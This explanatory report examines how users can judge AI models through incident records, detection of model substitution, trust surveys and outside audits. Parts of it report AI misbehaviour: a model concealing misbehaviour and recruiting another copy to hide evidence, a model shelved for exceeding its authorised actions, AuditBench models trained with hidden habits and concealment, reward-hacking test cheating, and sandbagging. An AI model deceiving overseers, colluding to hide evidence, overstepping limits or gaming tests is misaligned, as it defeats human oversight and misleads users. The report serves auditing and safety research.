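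The same thing happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, after its tests showed that this made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from this instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance.

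Anthropic had announced the first of these changes in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, while others complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Timely disclosure therefore helped less than one might expect.

In both episodes, users noticed that quality had fallen, but only Anthropic could find out why or how many people were affected. Users also had to take the company's word about its intentions. Anthropic says it never deliberately makes its models worse. The 4 March change is consistent with that claim only if the default setting does not count as part of the model, and this distinction matters little to users who see only the answers.

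### A different model behind the name

These users at least received the model they had chosen. People who buy access through a reseller may not, and they might never find out, because a substitute can score almost as well as the genuine model on some tests. In one unofficial service studied by Zhang and colleagues, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini produced replies resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93% and the genuine GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, but on competition mathematics they score 3.33% and 14.44%.

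The study's fingerprint test was fairly reliable when Zhang and colleagues tried it on services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, about one of the 11 failures among the 24 combinations they tested would be a false alarm. But a provider can prepare for such tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass as a stronger one. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider may substitute a model unintentionally, so a mismatch isn't always fraud.

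Substitution is harder to detect if the provider swaps the model for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model is wrong 5% of the time, and a substitute that is wrong 15% of the time answers one request in ten. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%. Even a customer who recognised every error would need about 8,200 answers from each service to detect the increase, by the formula for comparing two proportions.

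*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a method that needs only about 200 requests. The tester runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it would find each reply that the service returns:

z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A reply is surprising if the model was unlikely to write it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the batch if there are more than honest providers' settings would explain.

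On 26 apparently honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When the main substitute for each model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the settings. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. Customers would also be least likely to notice this sort of swap.

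Each test cost less than 16 cents in fees. But the method requires the advertised model's weights, so a tester could not use it on ChatGPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out more generally that many checks need access that neither users nor outside auditors have. Usually only a closed model's provider can say for certain which version produced a given answer.

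### How long the public waited

When only the provider can establish the facts, users depend on how quickly it publishes them. In the cases above, the full explanation came between one and six weeks after the trouble began. Disclosure took much longer for two incidents in 2026. One occurred in May during a test of Google's Gemini and was not confirmed until September. The other, on 18 June, involved OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September.

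| Event | Began | Account given | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 8 days |
| First of the three Claude bugs | 5 August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 43 days |
| Claude Code forgetting its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Gemini test incident | May 2026 | September 2026 | At least 3 months |
| Medicare portal incident | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 (to the government) | 84 days |

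The delays are not strictly comparable. Millions of people were using the flattering version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it, whereas customers may not see an incident that happens during a test. Anthropic also gave brief notices before its full account. By 12 September 2025 it had told users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Some delay is reasonable, because a company needs time to find out what happened, and announcing a weakness before repairing it could help attackers.

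Even a reasonable delay distorts the record, though. If incidents happen at a steady rate and each becomes public after the same delay, the number that have happened but are still unknown is, on average,

rate of incidents × delay

If one incident happens each month and each takes 84 days to become public, nearly three are always missing from the public record. The most recent three months will appear free of incidents whatever happened, and so will any model released in that time. At the end of August 2026, someone comparing Gemini with ChatGPT would have found no confirmation of the first incident, and the Australian government had not yet received a report of the second.

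### A model that users never met

Internal tests can also protect users before a release. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

No user could have contributed to this decision, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how bad the results were. Still, the decision is better evidence than a written promise to test would be that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. Giving up a planned release is expensive, and a company that ignored its tests would have little reason to do it. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

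Customers can learn less from the decision about the models that remain on sale. GPT-6 Astra may have passed the same tests easily or barely, and customers cannot tell which. They also do not know how many other models OpenAI or its competitors have shelved without press coverage, or released after similar results.

### The cases nobody reported

The cases described here are only those that somebody detected and made public. The record leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that a company found but did not disclose, so it cannot show how often models go wrong and can mislead readers about which developer is better.

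A developer that publishes many incidents may be careless, or it may look hard for faults and report them honestly. For example, one hypothetical developer has 20 incidents in a year, detects 16 and publishes 12. Another has 40, detects 12 and publishes six. Anyone counting published incidents would conclude that the second developer's models were twice as safe, although they went wrong twice as often.

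METR faced the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had privately told it about incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that detects these faults would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That inference is plausible for visible faults, but weaker for a model that is good at hiding them. METR acknowledges that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a normal pre-release test cannot settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

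## What surveys show about whom people trust and why

People form opinions about AI products despite the gaps and delays in the public record. Pollsters have asked thousands of people which products they trust. Reported trust differs a good deal between brands, but much of the difference comes from how many people know each one.

### Trust by brand

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes an online survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The institute is a research centre at the University of Oxford, and the polling company YouGov did the fieldwork in June and July 2025. These are the averages for the four most trusted products:

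| Product | Trust it | Distrust it | Net trust | Trust it, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | +12 | 63% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 11% | +7 | 62% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 7% | +5 | 63% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 16% | −4 | 43% |

The report gives the trust and net trust figures, and the other two columns are calculated from them. More people trusted ChatGPT than any other product, but more people also distrusted it. Among people who either trusted or distrusted a product, the share who trusted it was about the same for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so ChatGPT led because more people had a view on it. Each of the other products was trusted by fewer than one in ten people, mainly because so few had heard of it.

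In the US, the polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing". Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives the answers for March and April 2026:

| Brand | Trust it | Distrust it | No opinion | Trust it, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
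| Perplexity AI | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | 58% |
| DeepSeek AI | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and xAI's trust figure is calculated by subtracting its other answers from the total. Gemini and Copilot do well on either measure, but the order of the rest depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. Meta AI is trusted as much as Gemini among all adults, but less than Anthropic among those with an opinion. The last column also compares different groups of people. The quarter of Americans who have an opinion on Anthropic may follow AI closely and trust most AI brands more than other people do. A fairer comparison of two brands would include only people with an opinion on both.

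The level of distrust also depends on who is counted. Among Americans, 11% of all adults distrust xAI, compared with 37% of those who have heard of it and about 55% of those with an opinion.

Survey results also depend on whether the question names a company or its product. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT separately from OpenAI, and in the US ChatGPT's net trust is +18 while OpenAI's is +9. More people may know the product, but the gap complicates the ranking, which lists Google and Microsoft by product and OpenAI and Anthropic by company. Gemini leads OpenAI by 14 points but ChatGPT by only five.

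### Whether people trust what they use

The most trusted products are also the most used. In 2025, 22% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries used ChatGPT each week, 11% used Gemini and 6% used Copilot. According to C5N's *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), those shares had risen to 34%, 24% and 11% by 2026, and weekly use of Claude had risen from 1% to 7%. People may choose products they already trust, or grow to trust a product by using it. Another factor, such as which assistant comes with their phone, could also explain both trust and use.

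The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found a similar link between trust and use for news. Worldwide, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. People also use chatbots more in countries where they trust them more, and this relationship is much closer than it is for social media. The institute thinks trust matters more for chatbots because getting news from one is still a deliberate choice.

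In the same figures, the people who trust chatbots for news are often not the people who use them. Out of 100 people, about 10 get news from chatbots each week, of whom roughly four trust them and six don't express trust. Another 15 trust chatbots for news but don't use them for it. Felix Simon, a researcher at the institute, attributes people's growing use of AI for information more to convenience than to trust, according to Son Dakika's *Reuters Enstitüsü raporunda Türkiye'de habere güven yüzde 28'e geriledi* (2026).

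US trends point the same way. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but average net trust in ten AI brands fell from about 12 points to 8.5 in the last six months of that period. In Japan, Laughlin finds that use and trust rose together. To find out whether use affects trust or trust affects use, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give a randomly chosen group access to a chatbot and compare it with a group without access.

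Trust in a single product also varies widely between countries. ChatGPT's net trust is +80 in Nigeria and +3 in Canada. OpenAI offers much the same product in both countries, so most of the 77-point gap probably comes from differences between the people, which may include the tasks they use ChatGPT for and their habits when answering surveys.

Some changes in trust could be a response to real faults. xAI's net trust in the US fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest drop among the ten brands. Its chatbot Grok had made headlines for praising Adolf Hitler. Gemini gained six points over the same period. The survey did not ask people why their trust had changed, so it cannot show whether they were reacting to the models, the news or the companies' owners.

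### The reasons people give

In the 2025 survey, 54% of people had seen an AI-generated answer to an online search in the previous week, and half of those said they trusted such answers. When the Reuters Institute asked them why, many mentioned speed and convenience, and others said AI draws on vast amounts of information. Neither reason helps people pick out a good model, because a bad one can be just as fast and nearly all large models learn from vast amounts of text.

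Other people gave better reasons. Some said they trusted factual answers they could confirm elsewhere, and many said they checked answers about health or politics. If they do check, whether they rely on an answer depends on whether it is right.

A familiar parent company can also affect trust. Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind in Japan, which Laughlin thinks gives Gemini an advantage. Trust in Google Search is a good reason to trust Gemini only if Google takes similar care over both products. In the US, Meta AI is the only AI brand that most people who do not use AI have an opinion about, probably because they know Facebook.

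Few Americans think AI companies are open about their products' faults. In a survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible. Only 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, so most people agreed with neither that statement nor the one about being upfront. Another statement, that companies train AI on people's data without clear consent, drew agreement from 32%. These opinions are about the whole industry, so they give no reason to choose one developer over another. None of the 32 statements in this part of the survey mentioned independent testing.

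### How many people check the answers

How often people open the sources linked in an AI answer is a rough sign of whether they check the answer. Of those who had seen AI search answers in 2025, 33% said they always or often opened the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

People who trusted AI answers were more likely to click links often (46%) than people who distrusted the answers (20%), which is surprising if people click mainly to check. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may follow links to learn more, or may come to trust AI answers after seeing that the sources support them.

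The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* (2026) reports trust among active chatbot users alongside the finding that "only 4 percent regularly click through". The 4% is easy to misread because it is a share of everyone surveyed, not just of active users. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so about four in nine of those users regularly click through. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news, but the most common reason was still to get more detail.

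All of these figures are self-reported, and people may misremember their clicks or want to seem careful. They may also open a link without checking whether it supports the answer. A third of people who get news from chatbots have used one to check whether a news source is reliable.

People often do not choose the AI model whose answers they see. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) extended the survey to nine countries. Of the 18,921 people surveyed, 57% had come across AI in a search engine in the previous week, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). A year earlier, 19% of people could not say whether they had seen an AI-generated search answer. People who do not realise that an AI model wrote an answer cannot ask which model it was or who tested it.

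### What people want from a model

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what people mean by a trustworthy model, which questions about brands do not show. It uses an existing survey called PRISM, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries imagined giving an AI model its core principles and wrote a few sentences in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these answers by the values they mentioned.

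Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers. Friendliness and care came second, at 23%. Another 18% rejected a model that was biased or tried to influence them. People often asked the model to admit when it was uncertain.

Respondents did not all mean the same thing by truth. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who said more, some wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, and a smaller group mentioned science or fact-checking. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to censorship. A chatbot that follows official medical guidance closely would seem truthful to someone who wants expert consensus but might seem censored to someone who wants unpopular views, so the two could disagree about whether to trust it even if they agreed about what it does.

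The percentages are approximate, because when a second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and few came from poorer countries. They wrote what first came to mind, so the 51% who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

People who want the truth may not be able to recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 conversations that participants had with AI models. The model made factual claims in 12 of them, and nine of those 12 conversations had at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the model inventing things, while another dismissed correct answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. Fifty conversations with older models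 are not enough to show how often users misjudge accuracy, but they are consistent with the experiments in which people trusted a more accurate model less.

The paper also cites a 2023 international study by Gillespie and colleagues for the University of Queensland and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. In that study, institutional safeguards, perceived benefits and risks, and people's understanding of AI explained trust better than age, gender or education. People seem to care whether somebody oversees AI, though they can believe in safeguards that are weak or absent.

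### What a trust question measures

The brand surveys measure trust with a single question. Scharowski and colleagues warn that single questions are generally less suitable for complex attitudes than tested questionnaires with several items. The most widely used questionnaire has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. The researchers also present evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, which is a problem for net trust scores because they subtract distrust from trust. Meta AI and Anthropic both have a net score of +8 in the US, but 30% of Americans distrust Meta AI and only 9% distrust Anthropic.

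Small differences in method can change the result. In summer 2025, the Reuters Institute found that more people in the UK distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it, but Morning Consult's figures imply that its net trust there was about +7 that April. The two surveys used different samples, and trusting a company to do the right thing is not quite the same as trusting its chatbot. ECO reports that 72% of people who use AI for news in the nine-country survey trust the answers they get, while only 44% of users in the worldwide survey trust news from chatbots. Different countries may explain part of that gap, but people may also trust the answers they receive more than chatbot news in general.

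Pollsters also have to decide what counts as distrust. Laughlin states that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but this 63% includes 27% who said they trust it "a little".

How much people say they trust a system also doesn't reliably predict how much they will rely on it. Visser and colleagues cite research in which operators did not use an automated system if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. If two people gave a chatbot the same trust rating, the one less confident in her own judgement would be more likely to follow its advice. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do, for example whether they change an answer after seeing the model's recommendation.

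To judge whether a model deserves trust, researchers would need an independent measure of what people were asked about. Stanford's Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, and benchmarks mostly score what models can do. Neither measures whether a company will do the right thing, so they cannot show whether Americans are right to trust Gemini more than xAI.

A survey could make the comparison possible by asking a narrower question, such as which of two named chatbots more often misses a dangerous drug interaction. Researchers could then test both chatbots on a large set of questions about drug interactions. They would have to include pairs in which the less famous chatbot does better, because otherwise people who just picked the name they knew would appear to be good judges.

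## What outside auditors can find, and how users could rely on them

An auditor could test directly which of two chatbots more often misses a dangerous drug interaction. A user might need thousands of conversations with each chatbot to find this out, but an auditor can send thousands of questions automatically, have pharmacists mark the answers, and probably finish before either chatbot is next updated.

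Auditors may also see training data, system prompts and internal records, which no number of conversations would reveal. Experiments have begun to measure how much this extra access helps them.

### A search for planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a "reward-hacking" model, one that seeks high rewards in ways its designers did not intend. They also trained the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same teams could not repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

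Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work for Anthropic or its fellowship programme, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and planted faults in many more models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden habits. For example, one version always flattered users, and another deferred to them even when they were wrong. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

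The researchers taught each habit in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it. Many of the models revealed their habit when asked, so the researchers trained them again to hide it. A milder method showed the model example answers that didn't reveal the habit, and a stronger one also penalised answers that did. Combining the 14 habits with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

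The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each attempt, it questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden habit. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

### What conversation missed

When the agent could only chat with the model and write its system prompt, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found flattery, which shows in ordinary replies and which many Reddit users also noticed in ChatGPT. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Deference is harder to spot because it appears only when a user says something wrong, and the tester has to know that the statement is wrong.

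The agent did better on deference when it could read reports from Petri, a program that holds long and varied test conversations with a model. It succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with them. But the reports distracted it from other habits. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts without the reports, but in only 37 with them. Agents that read the reports asked the model far fewer questions of their own.

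The three most successful tools used the model in ways that a normal chat window does not allow. One gave the model raw text to continue, with no chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third wrote the first words of the model's reply (51.6%). In each case, a second AI model supplied many different inputs. Without the second model, these techniques worked no better than conversation, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

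Such a tool helped the agent audit the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely discovered this favouritism through conversation. When it made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated such users. It then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with milder concealment training.

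Tools that read or altered the models' internal calculations had mixed results. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their habit from documents and had the milder concealment training, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points for models with the stronger concealment training. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have.

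Some tools also found the right evidence, but the agent didn't understand it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only output the expected test answers. A tool that reads the model's internal calculations detected patterns related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so the experiment did not measure how useful the data would be, though it would probably have helped. Having the model continue raw text worked best, with success rates above 80%, on the models that had learned their habit from documents, perhaps because the model reproduced similar documents. An auditor with the training data could read the original documents instead of relying on the model to reproduce them.

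### What a planted fault cannot show

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a commercial model with a hidden fault would resemble, but the difference affects how much users can rely on a clean report. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault and an auditor never accuses a sound one. If the auditor finds 58% of the faults, a clean report raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 70%. If the auditor finds 22.2%, the probability rises only to 56%.

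Real auditors sometimes accuse sound models. The experiment could not show how often this happens, because every model in it had a planted habit. The agent also started from the premise that there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. An auditor who published nine false accusations for every true one would be of little use to the public.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually, so real faults could be harder to find. But the researchers trained these models to keep a secret, and many ordinary faults are not hidden in this way. A stronger agent or a team of people might also do better than Haiku 4.5. The experiment cannot show how many models on sale have hidden aims, because the researchers studied only habits they had put there themselves.

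*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. This makes test results weaker evidence of how models behave in everyday use.

### What each level of access can support

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. Although many of them work for organisations that assess AI models, and so have an interest in more auditing, they are frank about what each level would miss.

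| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, some training data, test logs, incident records and staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
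| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

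Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Level 3 or 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the highest level that existing audits had reached. They thought level 3 would be very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible.

The woman with high blood pressure does not need auditors to have the highest level of access. An auditor with ordinary access can find out how often a chatbot misses dangerous drug interactions by asking it questions that the developer has not seen. The auditor has to see the system prompt to find out whether a pharmacy chain has told its chatbot to favour the chain's own painkiller. Checking whether a developer published only its best test results takes the test logs, which auditors would get at level 2. Only the top two levels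 could go far towards ruling out that a developer had hidden something important from the auditor.

Outsiders can run the simplest of these tests without the developer's cooperation, but Brundage and colleagues warn that companies' terms of service can make researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, even for well-intentioned safety tests. They want developers and lawmakers to protect researchers who follow agreed rules.

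The outside evaluators with the most access mostly study other questions. When developers share confidential information with them, they usually look at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, or at whether the model deceives people. Their work can still give the public information it could not get itself. For example, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

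### New laws and voluntary promises

Illinois became the first US state to require annual audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflict of interest. It will judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and examine its internal controls.

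The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. A second article, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, says the state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full report, but the first mentions only the redacted one. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The law reaches well beyond Illinois because it applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Only a few models are large enough to be covered today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. For later violations it is $3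 million. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines.

The main limitation for an ordinary user is that the audits check whether a company follows its safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. An Illinois audit could therefore show that a developer had followed its own procedures for preventing a disaster, even though its chatbot gave poor advice about painkillers.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, though an order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Developers have some incentive to hire an auditor anyway, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability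 for harm.

To register, auditors supply details such as their certifications, the services they offer and a procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must display their registration number in advertisements. The number mainly shows that the auditor has given the state this information, though users might take it as a mark of quality. A voluntary second tier, for "independent verification organisations", requires a credential from the state and should be a better sign of competence, but users would have to know the difference between the two tiers.

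The September order also raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit embedded evaluators. An evaluator who works in the building could see decisions as they happen, unlike one who visits once a year. But the promise is easy to make, so it becomes good evidence only once the evaluators have real access and can speak publicly if they lose it.

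At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord covers internal controls and an external auditor. Tam notes in *United States* that several bills in Congress would require independent audits or other safety measures, but none has become law. A senior OpenAI executive has backed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

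Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

### From the audit to the user

Even a competent audit helps a user only if six other conditions hold. The audit must cover her question, the auditor must be independent, and bad results must reach the public. She must be using the version the auditor examined, the findings must still be current, and she must be able to understand them. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time.

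The scope of an audit is the easiest condition to overlook. Developers offer many versions of their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved one. A good result for an expensive flagship model would be weak evidence about a cheaper model offered to free users. A product can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. For example, a pharmacy chain might take a model that an auditor approved and add a system prompt that steers customers to its own brand.

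Publishing audit results is hard because auditors and developers usually work under confidential contracts. Developers can have a large influence on what is published, and sometimes even the evaluators' names stay secret. Companies may also fix faults before the results come out, so published findings will tend to look good. The model has improved in this case, unlike when a developer tries several auditors and publishes only the best result, but readers still lose information about how careful the developer was. A report could list both the faults and the repairs. AB 1405 requires something close to this, since reports on the audits it covers must include the results and measures to correct problems.

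The model that answers the user may also differ from the one the auditor tested, even if both have the same name. The company may have changed its filters, its system prompt or the rules that decide which model handles a request. At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word that the two match. At level 2, they would compare statistical signatures of the models, much as researchers did with unofficial resellers. They could also send some questions from ordinary accounts, in case the company treats known testers differently.

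Brundage and colleagues say that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. If a company releases a new version every two months and an auditor tests one version a year, the findings describe the current model for only a sixth of the year. Annual audits make more sense for things that change slowly, such as how a company decides whether to release a model. For everything else, Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this.

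They also want a public summary of each audit's scope, level and conclusions, and they want the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair. This would help a journalist or an insurer more than the woman with high blood pressure. She may not know what "level 2" means, and could easily take a good result on cyberattacks as a sign that the model gives good medical advice. Liao and Sundar describe earlier research that counts "specificity" as part of appropriate trust, meaning that people can tell which parts of a system deserve trust. To support this, a summary has to name the task its conclusions apply to.

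A summary for her might read: "In October, pharmacists checked this version's answers to 3,000 questions about drug interactions. It missed 4% of the dangerous interactions, while pharmacists missed 1%. We did not test other medical advice, and this result no longer applies once the company changes the model." She could understand this in half a minute and would know to ring the pharmacist.

Many people would never read even this, but they could still benefit if others did. A consumer organisation could recommend the better chatbot, or a health service could refuse to buy the worse one. Insurers could charge developers without an audit more. If this pressure kept bad models off the market, users would have less need to judge models themselves.

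### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues say this is how financial auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve the problem, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. The Illinois law requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts, but the developer hires them.

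In other industries, regulators or professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. That rule would be hard to follow in AI because there are so few leading developers. A firm that audited six of them for equal fees, and had no other income, would get about 17% of its income from each.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or businesses that use the models could pay for audits instead. Insurers are a promising choice, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would care most about harms they have to pay for, and a user who never discovers that bad advice made her ill will not make a claim. There is little evidence about how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of them.

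Changing who pays would still leave auditors dependent on developers for access. Where testing is voluntary, a company can decline to show its next model to an evaluator who embarrassed it over the last one. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure on evaluators, which is a good argument for compulsory audits. Standard contracts would also help, because companies could no longer shop around for the most convenient terms.

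Auditors may also be too close to the industry. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, or have worked for them. California's law bars auditors from checking their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. Stricter rules would leave fewer people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models. They suggest letting recent employees advise on narrow technical points while someone else leads the audit, and training academics as auditors.

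Somebody also has to check the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also give auditors a mix of sound models and models with planted faults. Because it would know which models were faulty, it could publish how many faults the auditors found and how many sound models they wrongly flagged. Users would then have something like a track record for auditors, which they currently lack.

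Developers could try to influence the overseers too. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and called it one of the country's strongest on AI safety. The company may want scrutiny, or it may expect the audits to be easy to pass. The published reports should give some indication of which after 2028, particularly if any contain serious criticism.

### Whether audits could give false reassurance

Audits could also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose 1,000 people ask an unaudited chatbot about a dangerous combination of medicines. It misses the danger 8% of the time, but half of the people check with a pharmacist, who always catches the mistake, so 40 people act on bad advice. An audited chatbot misses the danger only 4% of the time, but its users feel safe and only a tenth of them check, so 36 act on bad advice. Halving the error rate has protected only four more people. If the audited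 chatbot missed the danger 5% of the time, 45 people would act on bad advice, which is more than with the less accurate unaudited chatbot.

The experiments on labels suggest that this example may be too pessimistic. In the market experiment with good and poor AI systems, accuracy scores led people to choose better systems without making them delegate more often. Certificates had inconsistent effects on trust. But those studies were short, and people might gradually stop checking a chatbot that had carried an official seal for years.

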